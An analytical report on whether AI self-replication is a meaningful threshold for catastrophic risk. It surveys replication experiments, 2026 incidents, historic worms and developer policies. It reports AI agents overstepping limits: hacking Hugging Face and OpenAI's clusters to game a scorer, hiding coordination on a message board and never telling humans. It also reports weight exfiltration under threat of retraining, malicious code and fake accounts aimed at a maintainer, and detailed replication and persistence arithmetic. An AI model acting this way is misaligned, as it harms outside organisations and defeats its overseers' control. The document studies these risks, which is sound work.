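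Real members do not decide independently. They talk, so one who notices something wrong can warn the others, which probably helps a good deal. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, but a later correction reversed the increase. But a colleague can only correct what they recognise as coming from the AI, and few of the specialists studied by Herdagdelen and colleagues mentioned Claude in their reasons. If all five members consult the same model beforehand, they may also mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

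Principals also differ from the people in most of these studies, who had little at stake and no reason to be suspicious. Among Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' participants, knowledge of the subject made only a modest difference. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points with the less informed and 5.4 with the better informed. Stakes and suspicion may matter more, but nobody in these experiments had to decide whether to leave a system running after seeing signs that it was working against them.

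It seems plausible that an AI could already influence many small decisions inside a company, such as which test to run or whether an agent needs wider access, because one busy person makes each decision and either answer looks reasonable. Persuading a board to cancel a shutdown, or a government to hand over control of its weapons, is much further from anything researchers have measured. But the small decisions could still add up to a dangerous amount of access that no one approved as a whole.

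An experiment on committees would narrow the gap. Researchers could recruit people who make such decisions for a living, such as security managers and former officials, and have each group of five run a simulated AI project for a few weeks. Each group would then decide whether to shut the system down or extend its access, and part of the members' pay would depend on choosing correctly. A coin flip would determine whether the system was secretly trying to stay in service. The records would contain evidence of misconduct in some projects and none in others, so the researchers could distinguish groups that had been fooled from groups that had correctly trusted a good system. Some systems could talk to every member and others to only one.

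If the effects were as large as those in the table, an experiment would need about 24 committees in each condition, or 240 people in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between contacting no members and contacting all five. Detecting the effect of contacting a single member would take nearly 800 committees in each condition.

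## Experiments on AI systems: what a model that can copy itself can do

An AI system that can't win over its principals would have to keep itself running on hardware that nobody gave it. Since late 2024, researchers have tested how much of this task models can do, and the models have improved quickly. But in most of the tests, the researchers told the model to copy itself, and none of the tests measured whether the copies could do serious harm.

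### Copying without a break-in

In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University published *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*. They gave two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, a harness for running commands and told them to replicate themselves. The Llama agent produced a separate, working copy in 50% of trials and the Qwen agent in 90%. In their 2025 paper, the group tested 32 AI systems and found that 11 could replicate themselves. Air and colleagues report that one of the 11, built on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, succeeded in 70% of trials.

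These agents already had access to the machine they were copying the model to, and nobody was trying to keep them out. The task took some competence, much like setting up a model at home as a hobbyist.

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, splits self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, installing a copy on new hardware, and staying there for a long time. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the families, but a task counts as solved if any one of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 7% of its attempts at each task would score about 50%.

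Models did well at obtaining computing power, which included tasks such as navigating a cloud company's website. The institute (AISI) found them much weaker at installing copies and at keeping access to the machines. Black and colleagues concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time, though they were improving rapidly. AISI doesn't claim that a model that passes every part of the test could replicate itself from start to finish. If an agent completes each of ten steps 90% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will finish all ten in about 35% of runs.

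### Breaking in and installing a copy

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in more than 1,000 runs. In each prompt, they named a target machine and told the agent to break in, find login details and install a working copy. The agent had to discover the machine's weakness and work out how to install the copy for itself.

The researchers made the targets easy. Each had a single flaw and none of the defences that a company would normally add, and each held login details in a place where real web applications rarely keep them. The open-weight models had further help from a second agent, which took over the installation once the first was in, so that neither had to keep the whole job in its limited working memory. The table gives the results against the first target. The Claude and GPT agents were installing Qwen's weights, not their own.

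| Model | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Success rate | Rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
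| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

Refusals greatly affect the results for some models. GPT-5.4, for example, declined in 46 of its 82 runs. Air and colleagues exclude refusals because they want to measure ability, and because anyone can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing. The last column is a better guide to what GPT-5.4 would do under its developer's control.

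The jump from 6% to 81% in the Claude models has little to do with hacking. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, and so did Opus 4.5 in all 37. Opus 4 then usually failed to transfer the weights, and Opus 4.5 usually failed to get the new copy to answer a question. The later gains came from better installation, which is ordinary system administration. Customers pay for models that are good at this, so a rising replication rate on easy targets is weak evidence that a model has become more dangerous in other ways. That demand also makes the Beijing ban on self-replication expensive to obey.

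Copies could make further copies, but less reliably. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. The unattended chain across three continents produced three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Air and colleagues then ended it while the last copy was still working.

A population of replicators can grow even at a success rate of 6%, as long as each copy makes more than one other, on average, before somebody removes it. At 6% per attempt, making one copy takes about 17 attempts on average. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, 30 to 60 minutes, that is between 8 and 17 hours. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes another experiment, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, in which replication also relied on repeated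 attempts. When a machine resisted one copy, other copies tried it again in different ways.

The low success rate probably wouldn't stop the spread, but the shortage of suitable servers might. The calculation assumes that each copy can find 17 servers as poorly defended as those in the laboratory.

### From servers to TV boxes

Zhou and Freeman, at Anthropic, tried to get around the shortage of suitable servers by using widely available hardware. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. Each box has 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for a good model, so they split a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model into pieces and put one piece on each box. The boxes passed their results along a chain and together produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. People split the model, so this part of the work tested only the hardware.

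They tested installation separately. In the trial with nine types of hardware, Qwen3.5-9B tried to install a different model, Llama 3.1-8B. When an agent got stuck, the researchers started a fresh one and let it read earlier agents' notes. Over six generations, the success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, with no change to Qwen's weights. According to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese report on the paper, letting the small model consult Claude Opus 4.8 didn't help, because the small model couldn't formulate useful questions.

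To test spread from machine to machine, Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices and planted a worm on one of them. Directed by the open-weight model GLM-5.2, the worm reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. But GLM-5.2 is far too large for a TV box, and the worm installed Llama 3.1-8B on each device instead of a copy of GLM-5.2. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to carry them out in sequence.

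Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes Zhou and Freeman as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". He also reports that they regard the results on the eight devices as an upper bound, because they had left an access port on each device open to anyone. Another Chinese report, 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), points out that nobody has shown the full cycle on real TV boxes, where a single installation by Qwen3.5-9B would take an estimated 28 to 51 hours.

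Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They extrapolated from small models' recent gains of about 13.7 points a year on an index that combines many benchmarks. A small model that matches GLM-5.2 on the index might still be worse at tasks that require long chains of steps, where small models fail now.

*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports criticism from Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ. He objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, and that the researchers explicitly told the agents to spread and deliberately left the targets without a login. In his view the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still didn't demonstrate its headline claim. *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home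 devices, Anthropic warns* (Reuters, 2026) also mentions that the researchers had removed some security measures.

Kurtzer is right that nobody has shown a small model doing all this, although Anthropic's title says only that models "may be capable" of it. The instruction to spread seriously limits what the experiment shows about an AI leaving of its own accord, but it hardly matters for the risk from criminals, who would give the same instruction. The missing login matters in both cases, since success on protected devices would be lower by an unknown amount. Still, plenty of cheap devices have poor protection. Kimwolf, a conventional botnet (a network of hijacked devices), had more than two million of them at its peak, according to 爱范儿.

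Some of the public scepticism is about a bigger claim than Zhou and Freeman's results support. A month before their paper came out, Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that Dario Amodei feared a botnet of AI agents could take over the internet, and that experts doubted it could.

### Counting surplus copies

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested whether agents built on 21 models copy themselves without being told to, and whether they stop at a sensible number. Each model ran an online service on a cluster, which is a group of computers with software that starts or stops copies of a program on command. In the first setting, each model had ten trials in which requests piled up and the agent had to get the service back to normal. Two extra copies of itself were apparently enough to do this.

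Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves in every trial. Claude made 20 copies in total and never more than it needed. Qwen made 66 and overshot all ten times. A researcher who recorded only whether a copy had appeared would have given the two models the same result, and for this reason Zhang and colleagues call replication success a poor proxy for risk. They propose a risk score instead:

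risk score = S × (0.5 × O + 0.5 × N)

Here S is the share of trials in which the agent made at least one copy, and O is the share in which it made more than it needed. N depends on the total number of copies, which an S-shaped curve converts to a value between 0 and 1. A model that never copies itself scores zero, and one that copies itself reliably but sparingly scores close to zero. For the two models above, the sums are

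Qwen2.5-72B: 1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.00

Claude Sonnet 4: 1 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.05

The N term reflects rare but large excesses. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each overshot in one trial of ten, but GPT-4o made 38 copies in total and DeepSeek-V3 made 20. Most of the difference must come from the one trial in which GPT-4o overshot. GPT-4o scored 0.55, compared with 0.10 for DeepSeek-V3.

The contrast between Qwen and Claude did not hold in the second setting, where an automatic process kept shutting down the agent's instances while the agent had to keep its service available. Claude Sonnet 4 now overshot in 90% of trials and had a risk score of 0.95, while Qwen2.5-72B never overshot and scored zero. So a model's risk score in one setting is a poor guide to what it will do under different pressure. Also, with only ten trials, a model that never overshot could still do so about a quarter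 of the time.

Zhang and colleagues say that models which reason before acting copy themselves less recklessly. The Qwen3 models did so in the first setting, but the two scores cited for the second setting appear to be the wrong way round. The paper gives Qwen3-32B a score of 0.70 when it reasoned and 0.85 when it didn't. Yet the reasoning version copied itself just as often, overshot in more trials (70% against 40%) and made more copies (42 against 27), so the paper's formula must give it the higher score.

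In a variation on the first setting, the researchers told the agents not to use any of the cluster's resources. The paper's text reports perfect compliance by the Claude models, but its results table shows that only Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying, while Claude Sonnet 4 still made two copies in every trial. Claude Sonnet 4's risk score would stay at about 0.05, because the formula includes surplus copies but not disobedience. The disobedience matters more for a red line on unauthorised copying. However, the instruction was awkward to follow, because the agent still had to relieve the overload.

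"Risk" in this paper mostly means wasted computing power and disrupted services. An operator could delete the surplus copies, and the cluster held only the programs that called the Claude and GPT models, not the models themselves. The experiment indirectly supports the critics. If knowing that a model can copy itself isn't even enough to predict whether it will make too many copies, that knowledge alone is unlikely to help much in predicting catastrophe.

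### What a copying system would still need

*personality self replicators*, an online post about agents that spread by copying their character files, divides the threat into how hard the copying is to prevent, how hard the copies would be to shut down, and how much harm they would do if nobody managed it. The experiments have mostly dealt with prevention. To cause a catastrophe, a copying system would need at least four other things:

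- aims that lead to harm, which could be its own or those of the person who launched it
- skill at tasks that could kill or disempower people on a huge scale
- an income, or stolen computing power
- resistance to removal once people start looking for it

The table shows how far each group of researchers tested them.

| Test | Harmful aims | Skill at harmful tasks | Income or stolen computing | Resistance to removal |
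|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | No, the main trials told agents to copy themselves | No | No, agents had access already | Only in a few trials |
| Black and colleagues | No | Only skills useful for replication | Yes, as separate tasks | Yes, as separate tasks |
| Air and colleagues | No, beyond counting refusals | Breaking into easy targets | Stolen computing, from easy targets | No |
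| Zhang and colleagues | In part, since nobody told agents to copy themselves | No | No, the operator supplied the cluster | In part, by having agents keep a service running |
| Zhou and Freeman | No | Entering unprotected devices | Stolen computing, on imitation devices | No, they argue for it from the lack of a central point |

Evidence about models' aims is limited and depends heavily on the situation. Air and colleagues cite work by Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given the chance, the model then moved its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests, even though success rates in those tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. A model that tries to preserve itself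 also doesn't necessarily aim to hurt anyone, and a criminal's worm can do harm without the model having that aim.

Nobody has tested a self-copying system on a task close to the scale of a catastrophe. Breaking into a server with one known type of flaw is a first step towards a cyberattack, but it is very far from causing mass death. Whether such a system could earn income is almost as uncertain. The agents that stole computing power had no opportunity to earn any, and a replicator that loses machines faster than it finds them will eventually have no copies left.

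Resistance to removal is easier to reason about because people have been cleaning up infected household devices for years. One study, cited in Anthropic's paper and reported by 爱范儿, found that when internet providers cut infected customers off and told them why, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days. Without the notice, the figure was 74%. At a steady pace, 92% in 14 days means the number of infected devices halves about every four days, so the clean-up would outpace any worm that takes longer than four days to double. Without the notice, it would outpace only worms that take longer than a week to double.

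Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days, which is close to the threshold between a worm that the clean-up stops and one that keeps spreading. If every installation took 28 to 51 hours and none failed, the worm would double in one or two days, and the clean-up would slow it but not stop it. Failed installations help the defenders, as does the size of the weights, because an internet provider can easily notice a TV box that suddenly sends several gigabytes. But the calculation also favours the defenders by assuming that providers spot every infection at once and that no device catches the worm twice.

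These four requirements will tend to be met together, because a model that could break into well-defended servers would also be better at stealing computing power, staying hidden and attacking other things. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. This also makes replication against well-defended targets a better warning sign than anything Palisade or Anthropic has tested so far. It would still mostly be a sign of hacking skill, which researchers could test without any copying.

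### What a million TV boxes could compute

Copying is supposed to bring numbers, but numbers of what? In Anthropic's test 15 boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, or 0.026 per box. A million boxes would make up about 67,000 groups, each running one copy of the model, and together they would produce

1,000,000 × 0.39 / 15 = 26,000 tokens per second

Each copy would need 43 minutes to write 1,000 tokens, which is a page or two of text.

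量子位 gives an estimate from Anthropic's paper that a botnet of two million boxes would run about 133,000 copies and produce 80,000 tokens per second, matching 40 H100s, Nvidia chips that datacentres use for large models. That is 2,000 tokens per second for each chip, so a million boxes producing 26,000 tokens per second would match 13 chips. Halving the estimate gives 20 chips instead. The two answers differ because 133,000 copies at 0.39 tokens per second would produce only 52,000 tokens per second, not 80,000, and the report doesn't explain the discrepancy. A chip that serves many users at once might well produce more than 2,000 tokens per second, in which case the botnet would match even fewer chips.

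At Air and colleagues' rental prices, 13 to 20 such chips cost between $800 and $1,900 a day, less than the $2,400 worth of AI that OpenAI's median researcher uses daily. The comparison is rough because list prices for AI include the developer's margin, but a worm that had taken over $55 million worth of TV boxes would have about as much computing power as one employee at a large developer uses. This strengthens the critics' case considerably, because a misaligned system inside OpenAI could gain more by winning the trust of a second researcher than by spreading to another million TV boxes.

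The work would also have to suit the hardware. A million boxes could produce more than two billion tokens a day, enough for an enormous number of scam messages. But a task in which each step depends on the last can't go faster than one copy can write, which is a word every three or four seconds.

### Better small models and stolen chips

A supporter of the red line can reply that both sides of this comparison may change. If small models keep improving, each token will accomplish more even if the boxes never get faster. Small models currently waste many of their tokens. Saxton ran a 1-billion-parameter model on the cheap computer that controls his lights and gave it a list of three devices, and it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and doesn't exist. His model was much smaller than the ones Anthropic tested. A few years of progress could make a botnet of the same size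 far more capable.

Its income could rise too. Import AI relays an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a chip like the H100 would rent for more than $250,000 a year if it could run a true human-level software engineer. At that price, computing power equal to 13 to 20 chips would bring in $3 million to $5 million a year. It is unclear whether anyone would hire an engineer who writes this slowly. Everyone else would also have better small models, including the people trying to remove the worm, and the large developers would be running better models on vastly more chips.

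A replicator would gain computing power much faster by stealing datacentre chips than by taking over household devices. By the figures above, a typical server with eight H100s would match 400,000 to 600,000 TV boxes, and a few dozen such servers would have more computing power than any botnet of household devices yet seen. Palisade's agents have already installed working copies on machines with chips of this class, though only on easy targets. A replicator on these servers would also be easier to find, so it would have to accept a greater risk of detection in exchange for speed. Eight H100s rent for $20 to $32 an hour, and whoever pays for them has a reason to notice when somebody else is using them, while hardly anyone checks what a TV box is doing.

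However, computing power may not decide the outcome, because some routes to catastrophe need little of it. A system that knew how to make a dangerous virus would need only a few pages of instructions and somebody willing to follow them, and it could write the instructions in a few hours on 15 TV boxes. The other million boxes would only protect it against a shutdown. That protection matters little for a route that takes an afternoon, but much more for a system that needs months of help from people who would stop if they knew what they were helping with.

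## Incidents: attacks without copying and copying without catastrophe

Real events provide evidence on each half of the critics' claim. In 2026, AI agents attacked outside organisations from the computers where their operators had started them. Worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have spread widely without AI since 1988. The table sorts six events by whether the attacker copied itself and how much harm followed.

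| Event | Did the attacker copy itself? | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | No copying reported | Stolen passwords, private code and data, servers to rebuild |
| Attack on OpenAI's own research computers, 19 July 2026 | No copying reported | Stolen secrets, a cluster to rebuild |
| UK AI Security Institute's test, July 2026 | The reported conduct did not require it | None, according to the institute |
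| Morris worm, 1988 | Yes, to about 6,000 machines | Between $100,000 and $10 million |
| Conficker, from 2008 | Yes, to millions of machines | Clean-up costs, some spam and fraud |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Yes, through the networks of many companies | More than $10 billion |

None of these events was a catastrophe, and none involved an AI system that copied itself and then did great damage, so they cannot test the combination that defenders of the red line fear most.

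### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, and attack a practice target through one specified flaw. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' full ability, so it ran them without the safeguards that normally block hacking. Many of the exercises were probably impossible. OpenAI reports in its technical account of the incident that 198 of them have never been solved by any model.

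Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages, and used it as a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the board, which had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

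OpenAI (2026) said in July that the models attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. But METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any exercise. They attacked mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which they believed would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. As far as METR can tell, OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

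On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face passwords that users had left exposed online, and the next day other agents got into the company's servers. By OpenAI's account, the agents ran commands on 41 production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator access to a cluster. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions more than 17,000 events in the attackers' log. The company shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on the 16th. On the 17th OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. Three days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

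Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back. One avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. Another asked the board if it could email a researcher for access to some data, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person. These concerns rarely changed what the agents did, however. METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none of them did.

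Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt. If the prompt encouraged attacks on anything within reach, the agents would look more obedient than rogue. But METR, which saw about 1,300 transcripts, says the instructions clearly limited each agent to the specified flaw.

Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. If the agents had tampered with a popular model, users around the world would have spread the damage by downloading it, and no AI system would have had to copy itself.

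The attack supports the critics most directly because its agents were numerous from the beginning. Hundreds of them divided the work among themselves, and OpenAI had started every one that METR traced. The least reliable replicators in Air and colleagues' experiments would need 8 to 17 hours to make one copy. At that rate, a single instance would take three to seven days to become 700, and if each copy needed two top-end graphics chips, it would have to find and steal 1,400 of them.

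### Whether any agent copied itself

Neither METR nor OpenAI reports that an agent copied its weights or started an unauthorised instance of a model, but neither rules it out. METR ran twelve automated searches over the transcripts for conduct such as deception, tampering with records and evading security. None of these searches covered copying, and none of the seven questions METR had agreed with OpenAI to investigate did either. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did most of the reading, and METR cannot rule out that it gave a misleading picture. The lack of reported copying is therefore only weak evidence that none took place.

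The agents installed a small program on Hugging Face's servers that collected instructions and sent back results, while the models that wrote the instructions kept running at OpenAI. OpenAI's staff also removed six "pods" (packages in which programs run) that agents had created on the company's own computers. OpenAI does not say that any of the pods ran a model. None of this amounts to self-replication as defined here, because a remote-control program is not a working copy of the model that uses it.

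The agents showed little sign of wanting to survive. To learn more about the scorer, some volunteered for experiments likely to end their runs or make them fail. One volunteer was told to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another agent, which still had a very large budget, agreed to stop early after others urged it to, because it thought its prospects were already close to nil. Many of the volunteers thought they had failed anyway, so they were not giving up much. Still, a system that wanted above all to keep running would hardly have agreed. Copying would have been useful to these agents only if it improved their chances of passing the test.

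As a substitute for copying, the agents passed knowledge and plans from one instance to another, with OpenAI supplying both instances. About ten hours after one agent set up the board, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the new agent went on to direct hundreds of agents. Destroying the notes helped only briefly. OpenAI had wiped an earlier board on 6 July when it replaced the package store. It resumed its tests on the 7th, and by the 8th the new agents had built another board.

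The end of the attack is better evidence for the red line. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR does not know why, but thinks that some outside process probably killed them. Activity then fell sharply, a day before Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out. Whatever stopped the coordinators could do so because they were all running on OpenAI's machines. Copies running elsewhere would have continued the attack.

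### 19 July: the agents turn on OpenAI's computers

A week later, other agents working on the same exercises took over parts of OpenAI's research computers and parts of the system running the exercises. They gained administrator control of a cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. Some of these agents ran a different unreleased model. They found material that the earlier attackers had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. Once again, information carried over from the first attack to the second, not a copy of a model.

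METR's investigation did not cover that day, so OpenAI is the only source. The agents also had their deepest known access to the company's systems that day. Outsiders would be least likely to know about an agent reaching a model's weights if it happened then.

OpenAI could still end the episode. A monitoring tool raised an alarm at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the exercises about five and a half hours later. They removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding the cluster. By 23 July the company believed it had shut down every version of the research model, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more. So even a developer that hosts all its own instances can lose track of one for a few days.

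The company found the problem much harder to notice than to stop. Security software flagged unusual activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, but those on duty advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the package store offline. Staff found that someone had gained administrator access to the store. They closed that route and let the tests resume three days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company's training may have reinforced the behaviour, because models sometimes received rewards after exploiting their surroundings.

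In the same month, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which names the break-in as an example and would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems. OpenAI was already able to stop these agents, and a better switch would not have helped while nobody knew there was a reason to use it.

An alarm for unauthorised instances would probably have missed the attack too. In early 2026, METR assessed whether AI companies' own agents could create a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to a talk listing on Meetup, METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not hide it indefinitely. The agents in the July attack had permission to run, and only their project was unauthorised. They kept it going for almost two weeks before OpenAI understood what they were doing.

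### An attack on a software project

In July, during a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability with internet access on and safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Stratfor's *Cyber* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also took unsanctioned actions, and that both models tried to deceive real people.

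The institute later replayed the scenario (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). The model attacked no less often when it was told that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear when a model believes the situation is real. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

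Mythos did not need a second copy of itself for any of this. If the maintainer had accepted the code, the project's users would have installed it with their next update, spreading it further than the model could have alone. The fake accounts also let a single AI system pass for several people who agreed with one another.

These three incidents are good evidence that AI agents can do unauthorised things from authorised machines, but much weaker evidence that agents could cause a catastrophe that way. The damage was recoverable, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. An agent trying to do as much harm as possible might also have had stronger reasons to copy itself. And because the operators had already supplied the instances, nobody can tell from these events what the agents would have done with too few.

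### Two worms that did little with their copies

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm meant to spread quietly. By the FBI's estimate, it reached about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet within a day. It did not delete or steal anything. Morris had programmed it to check whether a machine already had a copy, but to install another copy anyway one time in seven, in case an administrator had faked the answer. He underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machines. Copies piled up until the computers slowed down or crashed. The US General Accounting Office later estimated the damage at between $100,000 and $10 million.

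The Morris worm is a small example of copying that did harm without a destructive payload, because the copies themselves used up machines' capacity. Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of harm when they counted their agents' surplus copies. The harm is naturally limited because people notice when a worm uses up a machine's capacity, and they can recover by removing the copies and restarting the machine.

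Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, spread much further and caused far fewer crashes. Estimates of its peak depend on the counting method but run to many millions of Windows computers. Its makers could have sent new instructions to all of them. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information about the makers, and the press expected a disaster on 1 April 2009, when a new version was due to start checking for instructions. That month, some infected machines received a program for sending spam and another that sold fake antivirus software. Little else happened. Cleanup was still expensive for some victims, including Manchester's city council, which spent about £1.5 million.

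A coalition of security companies and researchers deserves some of the credit, because it took over many of the internet addresses from which the worm would have downloaded instructions. But it could not remove the worm from people's computers. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found nearly a million machines still infected six years later, after the worm's makers had abandoned them.

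Conficker is therefore evidence for both sides. It copied itself on an enormous scale without causing anything close to a catastrophe, which supports the critics' claim that replication is not sufficient. It also survived its makers' loss of interest and an organised attempt to remove it, which is the kind of persistence that defenders say copying provides. By contrast, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were gone within four days of founding their message board.

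### NotPetya and the arithmetic of spreading

NotPetya combined spreading with a payload that made computers unusable. Its makers, whom the American and British governments identified as Russian military hackers, hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, a tax program that many firms in Ukraine used. On 27 June 2017 it began scrambling the contents of every machine it reached. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not restore the data. Greenberg (2018) reports in *The Untold Story of NotPetya* that the White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. The drug company Merck lost about $870 million.

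Most of the damage NotPetya did to the shipping company Maersk came from copying. According to Greenberg, the worm needed only one computer to get in, in Odessa, where a local manager had asked for the tax program to be installed. Without copying, the payload would have destroyed only that computer. But the worm spread through the company's network, and Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and lost $250 million to $300 million.

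This fits Mackie's INUS pattern. Spreading alone was not sufficient for Maersk's losses, since Conficker also spread, and the payload alone would have stayed on one machine. Together they were enough, on a network where one infected computer could reach nearly all the others. Damage on this scale does not require that combination, however. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count, and the insurer Parametrix estimated that it cost large American companies $5.4 billion. The update did not copy itself; customers had installed CrowdStrike's software and trusted it to update itself, so this was an accident of authorised deployment.

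When harm is a matter of degree, Mackie's "and" becomes something like multiplication:

harm = number of machines reached × harm on each machine

Conficker infected a huge number of machines but did almost no harm to each one. At Maersk, NotPetya hit about 49,000 machines, and the loss averaged $5,000 to $6,000 per machine. Replication amplifies whatever harm a program would do anyway, so it adds little if the program would do almost none.

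The formula is too simple in one respect, because the harm on each machine can grow as an attack spreads and more machines fail. Maersk kept about 150 copies of the records of who was allowed to use what on its network, and relied on restoring any lost copy from the others. NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline before the worm arrived. A firm can restore one lost computer from the others, but if it loses every computer at once, it may have nothing to restore them from.

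For an AI system, the number of machines in the formula becomes the number of instances, which its operators can start themselves, as OpenAI did in July with tens of thousands of agents. How much a ban on self-replication would prevent depends on whether a harmful system would get its instances by copying itself or from its operators. Blocking copying would have averted almost all the damage at Maersk but would not have helped in the CrowdStrike case, because there was no copying to block.

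Ordinary worms do not plan, so they are an imperfect guide to AI worms. NotPetya could not select its targets carefully, and it also damaged companies in Russia. The million machines still infected with Conficker sat idle because nobody was sending them orders. An AI worm could write its own orders, so it would not become harmless if its makers lost interest, and only cutting it off from them might not stop it.

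But an AI worm would also be much larger and harder to run. NotPetya was smaller than a megabyte and ran on ordinary office computers. The weights of the largest model in Air and colleagues' experiments are more than 100,000 times as large and need chips that few offices have. Greenberg reports that NotPetya brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. In the laboratory, a successful AI replicator took 30 to 60 minutes to make one copy, which would give defenders time to respond that NotPetya's victims didn't have, if someone was monitoring the systems.

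## How developers and governments classify replication

Several AI developers publish policies with capability thresholds, and Anthropic's 2023 policy featured replication prominently. Since then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all stopped treating replication as an ability that by itself requires stronger safeguards. Several official bodies still list it as something to assess.

### Anthropic's threshold of 2023

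Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) named deliberate misuse and "autonomy and replication" as two sources of catastrophic risk. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at ASL-2. A later model would need ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate by itself. ASL-3 called for security that would probably stop criminals from stealing the model's weights, and for intensive expert testing before release. If the company wasn't ready to meet these requirements, it had to pause training.

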